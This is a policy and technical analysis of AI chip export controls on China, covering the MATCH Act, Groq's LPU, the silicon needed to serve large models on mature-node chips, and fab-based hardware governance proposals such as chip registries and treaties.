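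Huawei's main bottleneck is currently high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than lithography, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that with Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Half of Huawei's 2026 processors probably use slower memory of the kind found in phones. About 430,000 others depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

Fedasiuk and Torres's own numbers support the same conclusion. They estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024 alone, each capable of up to 2.4 million wafer exposures a year. Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies. At 400 square millimetres each and a yield of 20%, those would take about 56,000 wafers. If each wafer needs 100 exposures, fewer than three scanners would be enough at their theoretical top speed, or seven at a third of it. SMIC's shortage of 7-nm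 capacity must therefore have other causes, such as etching and inspection equipment, experienced engineers, or the many other products that need the same scanners. A ban on new scanners wouldn't cut Huawei's output quickly.

### Wei Shaojun's 14-nm proposal

If memory is the bottleneck, a design that does without HBM could help more than a finer process. Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed one in late 2025 that would stack 14-nm logic directly above or below 18-nm DRAM, according to TrendForce (2025). Hybrid bonding would join the two by pressing tiny copper pads on one chip against matching pads on the other, which allows far more connections than wires running along a package. Wei calls the approach software-defined near-memory computing. Like many brain-inspired chips, it keeps memory close to computation, but it uses ordinary digital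 circuits.

According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, Wei argues that such a chip could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4-nm processors. He gave figures of 120 trillion operations per second at about 60 watts, with no indication of the numerical precision. 3DTested calls the idea strictly hypothetical and sees no evidence that anyone has built such a chip or could build it with the technology available in China.

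The claimed match could hold only for energy efficiency. Wei's figures work out to 2 trillion operations per joule. The H100 reaches about 1.4 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 2.8 trillion with 8-bit ones, so Wei's chip would be more efficient only if he meant 16 bits or more. It would run at about an eighth of the H100's speed at 16 bits and a sixteenth at 8 bits. Wei also described a supercomputer performing 10²¹ operations per second. At 120 trillion operations per second per chip, it would need 8.3 million chips and 500 megawatts for the chips alone.

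The underlying idea is worth taking seriously, because when a language model generates text, the speed of its memory often matters more than the speed of the arithmetic. AMD already sells processors with extra memory stacked on them, and the IBM and Micron team that computed in flash memory bonded that memory to 14-nm logic. But DRAM is harder to stack with logic, because its cells lose their charge faster when the logic heats them.

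Stacking is also available to other chipmakers. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, which it calls LogicFolding, and expects to reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre of package in 2031. Using Huawei's counting method, Ahmad and Wagner get 460 million for a 2026 AMD processor. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia will probably ship stacked logic in 2028, two years before the first Ascend processor that uses it.

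Flanders-China's *China using “chip stacking” to reach performance of embargoed Nvidia GPUs* points out that the export controls cover both of the processes Wei chose for his chip. SMIC's FinFET lines also still use mostly foreign scanners, although Wei speaks of a fully home-grown supply chain.

### One scanner for 28 nm and 7 nm

The wires on a typical 28-nm chip have a pitch of about 90 nm. An immersion scanner can print them in a single exposure, and the same machine can print the starting pattern for a 7-nm chip. The two jobs differ in how often the fab repeats the exposure, how accurately it aligns the results, and how it uses films and etching between exposures.

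This makes it hard to restrict one without the other. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States to base scanner controls on what the machines can do rather than the buyer's stated use. US rules already do this for some machines by setting limits on resolution and overlay, though a buyer may be able to upgrade a less accurate scanner after delivery.

Their example of the overlap is a scanner that was designed for 28-nm chips and that SMIC has tested for 7-nm chips. The news article they cite is about a Chinese machine, not a Dutch one. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from another Washington think tank, identifies the maker as the start-up Yuliangsheng. The example therefore shows how flexible immersion scanners are, but also that export rules may not control all of them permanently.

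For now, a Chinese 28-nm brain-inspired chip depends on the same suppliers as an Ascend processor. ASML ships about 90% of the world's immersion scanners, and Nikon of Japan is its only established rival. Chips at 65 to 130 nm need only dry scanners, which ASML, Nikon and Canon all sell and which are common second-hand. At 40 nm, TSMC and other foundries use immersion scanners for the finest layers.

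If scanners became scarce, a fab would also have to choose which chips to make with them. If a 7-nm wafer takes three times as many immersion exposures as a 28-nm wafer, Ascend processors would still provide nearly twice as much computation per exposure as SpiNNaker2, even at 20% yield. A shortage alone would therefore give China no reason to switch its scanners from conventional AI chips to brain-inspired ones.

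### The MATCH Act

Most Chinese companies can still buy all but the most advanced immersion scanners. Chinese customers bought 70% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024, according to CNAS.

A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would end that. Members of both parties introduced it in the spring of 2026. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous lithography writer @lithos_graphein (2026), says the bill would ban sales of all immersion scanners to China. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* adds that allies would get 150 days to align their own rules. If they refused, the United States could itself impose the controls on their companies. It would use the foreign direct product rules, since ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from its Californian subsidiary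 Cymer.

Servicing has been the most disputed part. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and CNAS argues that withdrawing it would badly degrade China's machines within a year. An early version would have banned servicing outright. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that under the negotiated text, ASML would instead need American permission to service restricted machines in China. The effect would then depend largely on how freely the US government granted permission.

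The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but its chances had improved. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott had not supported the measures before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

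The table shows how a full ban would affect fabs in China. The chips are examples of what each process can make, and most come from fabs outside China.

| Process | Example | Scanners | No new immersion scanners | No servicing either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 to 130 nm | NeuRRAM | dry | little direct effect | little direct effect |
| 22 to 28 nm | SpiNNaker2 | immersion | existing lines continue, new ones need Chinese scanners | gradual decline |
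| 7 to 16 nm, FinFET | Ascend 950, HERMES | immersion, with multi-patterning | as for 22 to 28 nm | fastest decline |
| EUV | Loihi 2 | EUV and immersion | already out of reach | already out of reach |

The least affected chips are also the slowest. The bill's other provisions might affect even the older production lines that make these chips, because it also covers equipment from Tokyo Electron.

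A loss of servicing would affect the choice between processes more than a ban on sales would. A scanner that drifts out of adjustment becomes useless for multi-patterning while it may still be accurate enough for single exposures at 28 nm. A country in that position would have 28-nm capacity that it could not use for Ascend processors. This is the most plausible way tighter controls could make mature-node AI chips more attractive.

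The government of the Netherlands, where ASML is based, called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Estimates of the cost to ASML vary with what they count. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Pascoe's *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (2026) cites a worst case in which the company would also lose up to half of its income from servicing immersion scanners.

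### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, estimates how different policies would change the gap between all the AI computing power installed in the United States and all that is available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, President Trump strikes deals that let Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the other, the US government enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences that currently let China buy Nvidia's H200 processor case by case.

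| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip output | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American total is the same in all four cases, strong domestic output raises Chinese firms' computing from 20% to 33% of the US level under a policy of deals, and from 6% to 20% under strict enforcement. That is a gain of 13 or 14 percentage points, and access to American chips adds about the same. Strong output narrows the gap much more under enforcement, from 17-fold to fivefold, but this is partly an effect of expressing the gap as a multiple. By 2030, China's fabs could make up for nearly everything that strict enforcement took away, but only if they expand successfully.

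Epoch AI's work suggests that strong output is the less likely case. Epoch expects SMIC to remain at 5- to 7-nm-class processes until 2030, with about half the transistor density of TSMC's best at any given time, and expects the HBM shortage to ease only gradually. Rhodium thinks the most likely policy is an inconsistent one that falls between the two scenarios, because Trump fears Chinese retaliation and his advisers disagree.

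### Delay or self-reliance

Supporters of tighter controls can point to Huawei's share of under 4%, and to the TSMC dies and South Korean memory in many of its earlier processors. They see immersion scanners as the gap in a policy that otherwise works. CNAS adds that SMIC's chips should not be ignored despite their lower quality, because China can compensate by using more of them and has plenty of electricity to run them.

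Critics think that export restrictions help create the Chinese chip industry they are meant to prevent. ASML has argued that a forced ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). SMIC's results fit that view, since export controls have given it a captive market and the profits to expand. The Chinese government has also had SMIC license its 7-nm-class processes to another foundry, Hua Hong. Ahmad and Wagner warn that sanctions against a single company become less effective once other companies have its methods, and that Chinese chips can be strategically important even if they don't match TSMC's.

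Both effects are real, and the dispute is largely over what China would do if the controls were looser. CNAS replies that China has sought independence in chips for more than a decade and won't change course. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, Ma (2026) reports that industry observers also consider the trend irreversible, whether the United States tightens its controls or relaxes them. If they are right, looser controls would give China more machines without making it less determined to replace them.

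Purchases since 2022 also suggest that Chinese chipmakers still rely on foreign equipment. SMIC and other Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading foreign suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, when the main controls began. Some of this was stockpiling, which gradual restrictions encourage by giving buyers time. The purchases added to China's stock of foreign scanners, which includes an estimated 350 immersion machines and still needs spare parts.

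The value of a delay depends on how quickly AI advances during it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine, but CNAS says it won't be commercially viable before 2030. Some American AI companies and officials expect AI systems to start building their own successors by then, and believe that whoever has the most computing power at that point will gain a decisive lead. On that view, a few years' delay justifies losing the Chinese market. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others expect AI to advance more gradually, which would make control of the chip industry in the 2030s more important.

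## Groq's 14-nanometre chip and the silicon needed to serve a large model

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Groq, a Californian start-up, has offered a commercial service based on a chip that doesn't use HBM, called the language processing unit (LPU). The LPU is an ordinary digital processor with no spikes or analog circuits, but like most brain-inspired chips, it keeps a model's weights next to the circuits that use them. It has run much larger models than any brain-inspired chip has.

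*Groq Inference Tokenomics* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that GlobalFoundries makes Groq's first LPU on its 14-nm process. That process uses FinFET transistors and no EUV lithography, so the chip is evidence about older manufacturing but not about mature nodes.

### Inside the chip

The LPU measures 25 by 29 millimetres, or 725 square millimetres, and runs at 900 MHz, as Abts, Ross and colleagues (2020) report in *Think Fast*. It has 230 megabytes of SRAM and no external memory.

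Most processors consist of many similar cores, each with its own memory, arithmetic and control circuits. Groq's chip instead groups these parts by function into strips. Some strips only store data, some only multiply, and data flow across them. The compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions, works out in advance which numbers reach which strip in each clock cycle. The chip therefore needs no circuits to resolve conflicts while it runs, and instruction control takes up less than 3% of its area.

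The multiplying strips contain four arrays of 320 by 320 units. Each unit multiplies and adds once per cycle, which counts as two operations:

4 × 320 × 320 × 2 × 900 million = 737 trillion operations per second

Groq's 14-nm LPU performs about 1 trillion 8-bit operations per second per square millimetre. The H100 is only 2.4 times as fast per unit area. SpiNNaker2 is about 22 times slower than the LPU per unit area, and HERMES, also a 14-nm chip, is less than half as fast as the LPU even in its fast mode.

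The LPU's total processing performance (TPP) is about 5,900, above the US limit of 4,800. It has only 26.8 billion transistors, according to *Tricking AI chips into Simulating the Human Brain* (2023). The LPU is thus an exception to the US government's assumption that a product with fewer than 30 billion transistors is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip.

### 576 chips for one model

Llama-2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights. For its demonstration, Groq stored each weight in 8 bits and kept most intermediate values at 16. The weights therefore took up 70 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 305 LPUs. Groq used 576, which one of its engineers confirmed in a comment quoted in *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU*.

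The 576 chips have 132 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves about 62 for everything else. Much of that goes to the key-value cache, the model's stored results for earlier tokens. Patel and Singh calculate that this model needs 1.3 gigabytes of cache for a text of about 4,000 tokens, so the system has room for fewer than 50 conversations of that length at once.

Groq (2023) announced a speed of more than 300 tokens per second for each user. The speed comes from the SRAM in each LPU, which the chip can read at 80 terabytes per second, or in full in about 3 microseconds. An H100 reads its HBM at about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading 70 gigabytes of weights takes 21 milliseconds. If it has to read all the weights for each token, a single H100 can't give one user more than about 48 tokens per second.

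Several GPUs can share the work of reading a model's weights. Patel and Nishball give about 280 tokens per second per user for eight H100s running Mixtral, a model that uses only 13 billion of its 47 billion weights for each token. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, could raise that to about 420. Even so, Groq's 14-nm system was among the fastest for an individual user, which matters for voice assistants and software agents that call a model many times in a row.

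### Nvidia's licence and the move to 4 nm

In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, paying $20 billion according to SamMobile (2026). Groq announced that its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, would join Nvidia, while Groq would remain independent and keep its cloud service running. Former Groq engineers have since sued the company's board, alleging that it kept billions from other shareholders (Downing, 2026). Groq now plans to install Nvidia's systems, which use Groq's designs.

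The price shows how valuable the design is, but the current version no longer uses an old process. Samsung makes that version, the Groq 3 LPU, on a 4-nm process, according to ServeTheHome (2026).

| | First LPU | Groq 3 LPU |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 14 nm | 4 nm |
| SRAM | 230 MB | 500 MB |
| 8-bit operations per second | 737 trillion | 1,200 trillion |
| SRAM reading speed | 80 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
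| Links to other chips | 0.48 TB/s | 2.5 TB/s |

*NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* notes that the increase in memory is small. Memory and arithmetic roughly doubled over several generations of manufacturing, while the links between chips became five times as fast. If the two chips are similar in size, an old node handicaps an SRAM-heavy design less than the node's name suggests.

Nvidia also pairs the LPU with GPUs. According to Nvidia, the GPUs process the prompt and handle attention, the step that reads the key-value cache. A rack of 256 LPUs computes most of the remaining steps for each new token. One rack generates 11,000 tokens per second with a 31-billion-weight model, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), but GPUs remain the most efficient choice when only total output matters.

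### Silicon for one copy of a model

The same sum for other chips gives the least silicon that could hold one copy of a large model. The table rests on these assumptions:

- Digital chips store each weight in 8 bits and use all their memory for weights.
- Analog chips store as many weights as their makers report, whatever the precision.
- A 300-mm wafer provides 70,700 square millimetres, with no defects and no waste at the edge.
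- The H100's five HBM stacks each contain eight memory dies and a base die, at about 110 square millimetres per die.

The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, according to Katti and colleagues. Its memory adds about 4,950 square millimetres of silicon, six times the processor's area.

| Chip | Process | Chips, 70 billion weights | Wafers | Chips, 1 trillion weights | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
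| NeuRRAM | 130 nm | 44,500 | 100 | 636,000 | 1,430 |
| HERMES | 14 nm | 16,700 | 34 | 238,000 | 486 |
| SpiNNaker2 | 22 nm | 3,540 | 5.1 | 50,500 | 73 |
| Groq's first LPU | 14 nm | 305 | 3.1 | 4,350 | 45 |
| NOR flash chip, 2022 | 40 nm | 875 | 2.4 | 12,500 | 34 |
| H100 with HBM | 5-nm class, plus DRAM | 1 | 0.08 | 13 | 1.1 |

Groq's actual system of 576 chips takes up 5.9 wafers. Whole chips don't fit neatly on a round wafer, so HERMES would need about 38 wafers rather than 34, and 48 if a fifth of the chips were defective.

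The comparison favours HERMES in one respect, because its weights are only about as precise as 3- or 4-bit numbers. At 4 bits per weight, SpiNNaker2 would need half as much silicon as the table gives. None of these figures applies to training, which would need several times as much memory as running the model and would constantly rewrite the weights.

### The memory cells on their own

Memristor cells are far smaller than these totals imply. Engineers often state cell sizes in units of F², where F is the smallest feature that a process can print. *Fully-Binarized, Parallel, RRAM-based Computing Primitive for In-Memory Similarity Search* (2022) reports a cell of 30F², with one transistor and one RRAM device, on a 130-nm chip. Suppose the same layout worked at 28 nm, with F equal to the node's name:

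30 × 0.028² = 0.0235 square micrometres

With two cells per weight, as in NeuRRAM, the cells for 70 billion weights would take up about 3,300 square millimetres, less than 5% of a wafer. HERMES needs 730 times that area. At 22 nm the cells would take up about 2,000 square millimetres, and HERMES's area would be almost 1,200 times as large.

Real cells are unlikely to shrink that well. *OTTER* (2026) adds RRAM devices measuring 200 by 200 nm to a 28-nm TSMC chip. At 0.04 square micrometres, each device alone is larger than the whole scaled cell. TSMC's 22-nm RRAM product takes up about 0.057 square micrometres per cell, including supporting circuits, which is four times the scaled figure for that node. At the product's density, the model's cells would fill 11% of a wafer, and HERMES would still need 300 times as much area.

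The dimensions that Le Gallo and colleagues give for HERMES help explain the gap.

| What the area includes | Square micrometres per weight |
|---|---|
| The whole chip | 34 |
| Its 64 cores | 21 |
| The memory arrays alone | 8 |
| Two scaled RRAM cells at 28 nm | 0.05 |

Removing everything except the arrays would make the chip only about four times smaller, and it couldn't work without most of those circuits.

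The largest difference is within the arrays, where each weight needs eight transistors that can carry large write currents. The converters also restrict the layout, because each is as tall as two cells. With smaller cells, either the converters would have to shrink too or several rows would have to share one, which would slow the chip.

Existing chips give some idea of how much area a better design could save. The 40-nm flash chip is made on a much older process than HERMES, yet it takes up about 2.4 square micrometres per weight in total, one-fourteenth as much. IBM and Micron's stacked flash improves on HERMES about 50-fold, although that figure leaves out circuits that only a test chip needs. A gain of 14 to 50 times would reduce one copy of the 70-billion-weight model to between 0.7 and 2.4 wafers. No comparable memristor chip has achieved such a gain, and the rest of the 730-fold difference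 is largely area that a working chip needs.

### From silicon to cost per token

A system with 400 times as much silicon as an H100 can also do more computation, so each token doesn't necessarily cost 400 times as much. In their fast mode, 16,700 HERMES chips have the same peak speed as 530 H100s. If enough people used the system to keep every chip busy, it would be fair to compare it with 530 H100s rather than one.

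| Chip | Silicon per copy, relative to an H100 with HBM | Silicon per unit of peak speed, relative to an H100 without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| HERMES | 420 times | 5.5 to 22 times |
| SpiNNaker2 | 63 times | 54 times |
| Groq's first LPU | 38 times | 2.4 times |
| NOR flash chip | 29 times | 28 times |

Counting HBM in the last column would make the H100's area seven times as large and put HERMES's fast mode slightly ahead. But keeping the weights in memristors removes the need for HBM only while few people use the system. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so HERMES could in theory generate 7.5 million tokens per second, enough for 25,000 users at Groq's speed. At 1.3 gigabytes each, their key-value caches would take up about 33 terabytes of fast memory, as much as the HBM of 400 H100s.

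GPUs get most of their advantage from batching, in which one reading of the weights serves many users. Patel and Nishball estimated that companies running Mixtral at 16 bits had to serve at least 64 requests together to make a profit. For such batched service, they found that Nvidia's hardware delivered about ten times as much output per dollar of components as Groq's. Groq's hardware did better when the aim was the fastest response for each user.

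Wafer prices explain little of this difference. Patel and Nishball put a 14-nm wafer at under $6,000 and an H100 wafer at about $16,000. A wafer holds about 72 LPUs or 63 H100s, so before defects each LPU costs roughly $83 and each H100 roughly $254. HBM adds about $1,150 to each H100. The silicon for Groq's 576 chips costs about $48,000. The silicon and memory for two H100s, which could hold the same model and its caches, cost about $2,800. At the 14-nm wafer price, the HERMES chips for one copy of the model would cost about $230,000, excluding the small extra cost of adding the memristors.

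The H100 also needs advanced packaging to connect its processor to its HBM. The LPU uses neither HBM nor this packaging, so it avoids both chokepoints. Nvidia can switch off some faulty parts of a chip and still sell it, which Patel and Nishball thought would be harder with Groq's design. Groq's system for Mixtral contained 144 ordinary processors and 144 terabytes of ordinary memory in addition to its 576 LPUs. *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU* implies a price of about $20,000 for each Groq card, roughly 240 times the cost of the bare silicon.

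Power can cost more than wafers. An LPU draws 185 watts, according to *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024), so 576 of them draw 107 kilowatts. Two H100s draw at most 1.4 kilowatts. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for the LPUs costs about $75,000.

Patel and Singh put Groq's energy use at 1 to 3 joules per token. At 107 kilowatts, the system would therefore generate 36,000 to 107,000 tokens per second, enough for 120 to 360 users at 300 tokens per second each. Its memory can hold the caches for that many users only if their texts are short or the cache is compressed. HERMES would use about 0.2 joules per token at the efficiency measured for its image-recognition layer, but this estimate excludes the energy used for attention and any traffic between chips.

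That traffic could be considerable. The largest weight matrices in Llama-2 70B have 8,192 by 28,672 entries, or 235 million weights. One almost fits on a single LPU but would take up 56 HERMES chips. Each multiplication by that matrix would then require sending inputs to dozens of chips and adding up their partial results. Each LPU has 16 links for this, whereas the links on HERMES couldn't carry all the data even between layers on the same chip.

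### One accelerator at seven nodes

Comparisons between real chips mix the effect of the node with differences in design. Ganti and Xu (2026), who work for the chip-design company XgenSilicon, separate the two more cleanly in *From LLM to Silicon*. Their software searched for the best version of one digital accelerator at each of seven nodes. The accelerator runs Llama 3.1 8B and keeps its 16-bit weights in read-only memory (ROM) on the chip. The results are estimates from a model of the hardware.

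| Node | Cores | Clock (MHz) | Area (mm²) | Tokens per second | Power (W) | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 1,722 | 1,000 | 648 | 29,809 | 51.4 | 580 |
| 5 nm | 1,521 | 820 | 929 | 21,612 | 57.2 | 378 |
| 7 nm | 1,122 | 570 | 1,220 | 11,115 | 46.2 | 241 |
| 10 nm | 702 | 520 | 1,572 | 6,388 | 25.1 | 254 |
| 14 nm | 462 | 400 | 1,992 | 3,264 | 14.2 | 230 |
| 22 nm | 256 | 250 | 2,882 | 1,155 | 7.1 | 163 |
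| 28 nm | 132 | 250 | 3,545 | 623 | 3.8 | 165 |

The 28-nm version is 5.5 times as large as the 3-nm one, generates 48 times fewer tokens per second and produces 3.5 times fewer tokens per joule. Per square millimetre, it generates about 260 times fewer tokens per second. The comparison with 7 nm matters more for China, whose fabs can make 7-nm-class chips. The 28-nm version is 2.9 times as large as the 7-nm one, generates 18 times fewer tokens per second and uses 1.5 times as much energy per token.

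The speed figures exaggerate the effect of the node. The weights take up so much room at 28 nm that the software's design has one-thirteenth as many cores as at 3 nm, but a designer could choose a different number. At 14 nm, the estimated design performs about 0.026 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, while Groq's real chip performs 1 trillion. Groq's figure is for 8-bit numbers, which are easier to compute with, but that can't explain a 40-fold difference.

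However, the study treats each version as a single chip, and only the 3-nm one is small enough for a scanner to print in one exposure. The 28-nm version would have to be split into at least five chips, and the estimates leave out the links between them.

Ganti and Xu also designed low-power versions for SmolVLM, a small model that handles images and text. The 28-nm version takes up 125 square millimetres, seven times as much as the 3-nm one, but it draws only 9.5 milliwatts, compared with 6.4, and is slightly faster. For a small device that needs only about ten tokens per second, the only large drawback of an old process is the extra silicon it needs.

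### Wafers and fab capacity

SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, forecast in 2024 that Chinese fabs would have capacity for 10.1 million wafers a month in 2025, out of 33.7 million worldwide. It counts in 200-mm wafers, so these figures equal about 4.5 million and 15 million 300-mm wafers. They cover every kind of chip, including memory and power devices. On the rough assumption that 5% of this capacity can make planar 22- or 28-nm logic, China would have about 225,000 suitable 300-mm wafers a month, and the world about 750,000.

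If a mature fab could match HERMES's density, one copy of a frontier-scale model with a trillion weights would need 486 wafers. That is about 0.2% of China's assumed monthly mature-node capacity, so one month's output could hold many copies.

Serving a large population requires far more silicon. The next table shows how many wafers it would take to match the peak speed of the AI processors that Huawei and Nvidia are each expected to produce in 2026. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of 880,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

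| Target | With SpiNNaker2 | With the 40-nm flash chip |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output | 550,000 wafers | 280,000 wafers |
| Nvidia's 2026 output | 14 million wafers | 7.4 million wafers |

Matching Huawei with SpiNNaker2 chips would take about a fifth of the assumed Chinese capacity for a year. Matching Nvidia would take all of it for more than five years, or all of the assumed world capacity for 19 months. If only 2% of Chinese capacity were suitable instead of 5%, matching Huawei would take half of the suitable capacity for a year.

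A government might divert wafers from other industries to reach the first of these targets, but probably only if SMIC's more productive 7-nm-class lines stopped running or ran short of memory.

### What would change the result

A lasting shortage of HBM would make chips that hold all their memory on the die more attractive. A design like Groq's, made on a Chinese FinFET process, would probably benefit most, because it stores more weights per square millimetre than SpiNNaker2 or HERMES and computes much faster.

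Building a model's weights permanently into the chip could change the figures more. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes doing this with 28-nm logic circuits. It projects that the design would use 50 to 100 times less energy and cost $52 to $165 per unit at a volume of 10,000. The proposal has not led to a chip, but the start-up Taalas has built a similar one at 6 nm. Ganti and Xu list its speed as 16,960 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B and its area as 815 square millimetres.

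At the Taalas chip's density, 70 billion weights would take about a tenth of a wafer, close to the silicon in an H100 and its HBM. At the density of Ganti and Xu's 28-nm design, they would take 0.44 of a wafer, far less than on any of the mature-node chips above. Because the weights are permanent, each new model needs new chips, and a chip could be out of date within months of leaving the fab. These chips would suit a stable model that many people use, such as a translator or a voice assistant. They also use ordinary digital circuits, which SMIC's 7-nm-class process could make smaller and faster than a 28-nm line could.

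## Governance proposals that rely on a few fabs and toolmakers

No mature-node chip can yet compete with Nvidia's processors in a data centre. But governments would need to keep hardware controls in place for years, and a better design could arrive in that time. The harm it did would depend on which features of computing hardware the controls rely on. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through hardware on four:

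- Computing power is detectable. Large AI systems need thousands of chips in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts.
- It is excludable. The owner of a chip can refuse to let others use it, whereas nobody can recall a dataset or an algorithm after publication.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and check their speed, memory and connections.
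- It has a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies control the key steps.

Sastry and colleagues think concentration strengthens the other three properties. But they claim a concentrated supply chain only for chips of 7 nm and below, and acknowledge that the supply chain for chips in general is far less concentrated. A competitive 28-nm chip would therefore weaken proposals that start at the fab more than any others.

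### Proposals that start at the fab

Export controls work only if a buyer who is refused a chip can't get one elsewhere. Other proposals would track chips from the fab onward.

One such proposal is an international registry of AI chips. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique identifier during production, and every later owner would report its transfer. The registry would fail if a fab secretly made unrecorded "ghost chips". Sastry and colleagues consider this unlikely because it is so hard to build a fab anywhere near the state of the art. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14 nm in 2023, which keeps the task manageable.

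Governments could also require manufacturers to build controls into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. The second processor could verify the chip's approximate location or limit how much computing the chip contributes to training a model.

Other countries would trust such a device only if they could oversee its production. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes registering fabs and even individual manufacturing machines, so that inspectors could make random checks that machines were on their registered production lines. Inspectors would also test a sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, that sample would have a 63% chance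 of including at least one.

Treaties to limit AI development would combine several of these measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such treaties or for ways to verify them. The table shows how many of the eight include each measure.

| Measure | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Fab inspections | 3 |
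| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Export controls on fab equipment | 2 |
| Limits on chip production | 2 |
| Export controls on other chips | 1 |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes fab monitoring in which inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab had the capacity it claimed and wasn't making or distributing chips without permission. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking failed, treaty members could halt production altogether, because there are only a handful of the necessary fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers.

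### What the proposals say about unconventional chips

Most of these authors write little about unconventional hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to AI accelerators. Sastry and colleagues describe neuromorphic chips in a footnote as useful mainly for inference and still dependent on the silicon supply chain. That description remains accurate, but inference makes up most AI computing, so it is a large exception.

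Aarne and Petrie leave the definition of an AI-relevant chip to negotiation and expect countries to keep revising it. They cite the US export-control entry 3A090 as evidence that an imperfect definition can work. They argue that after BIS revised the entry in 2023, smuggling replaced legal ways around the controls.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are franker about the risk. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on keeping track of chips, and they concede that it would fail if AI methods that need far less computing succeeded. They mean alternatives to deep learning, but a new kind of chip could weaken the treaty in a similar way if any fab could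 make it.

In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal warn that export controls based on computing thresholds "may entirely miss neuromorphic chips", because a spiking chip can do a task with few conventional operations. Their main example is IBM's NorthPole, which generated 42 tokens per second per watt in a language-model test, about 73 times as many as an H100.

That example doesn't support the warning well, because the H100 was handling one request at a time, which wastes most of its capacity, while the NorthPole system handled 28. NorthPole's FinFETs also bring it under the US presumption for foundries.

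Kashif and colleagues also group together two different kinds of threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations over a model's whole training, whereas US export rules measure a chip's speed. The European threshold still applies to a model that a company trains on GPUs and then moves to a spiking chip, because the training operations have already been performed.

Their account of the supply chain is more persuasive. They call it "juvenile", with small production runs and high initial costs for designs that mix analog and digital circuits. If several countries required local production or certification, manufacturers would have to pay many of those costs again in each one. Buyers would then have fewer suppliers and pay higher prices, and the low-power hardware that many policymakers want would spread more slowly. Strict rules aimed at a future threat would first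 burden small companies that aren't currently a threat.

### How many more fabs to watch

If a 28-nm chip became competitive, inspectors would have about 19 more large fabs to watch. That figure comes from dividing the world's capacity on planar 22- or 28-nm lines, assumed earlier to be 750,000 wafers a month, by the 40,000 a large fab handles. The real number would be higher because many fabs are smaller, but the list of fabs would still only roughly double.

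A competitive chip made at 130 or 180 nm would be much harder to control. Fabs of all kinds can together process the equivalent of about 15 million 300-mm wafers a month, as much as 375 fabs that each process 40,000. Many existing fabs make memory or power chips, but older logic fabs tend to be small and spread over many countries.

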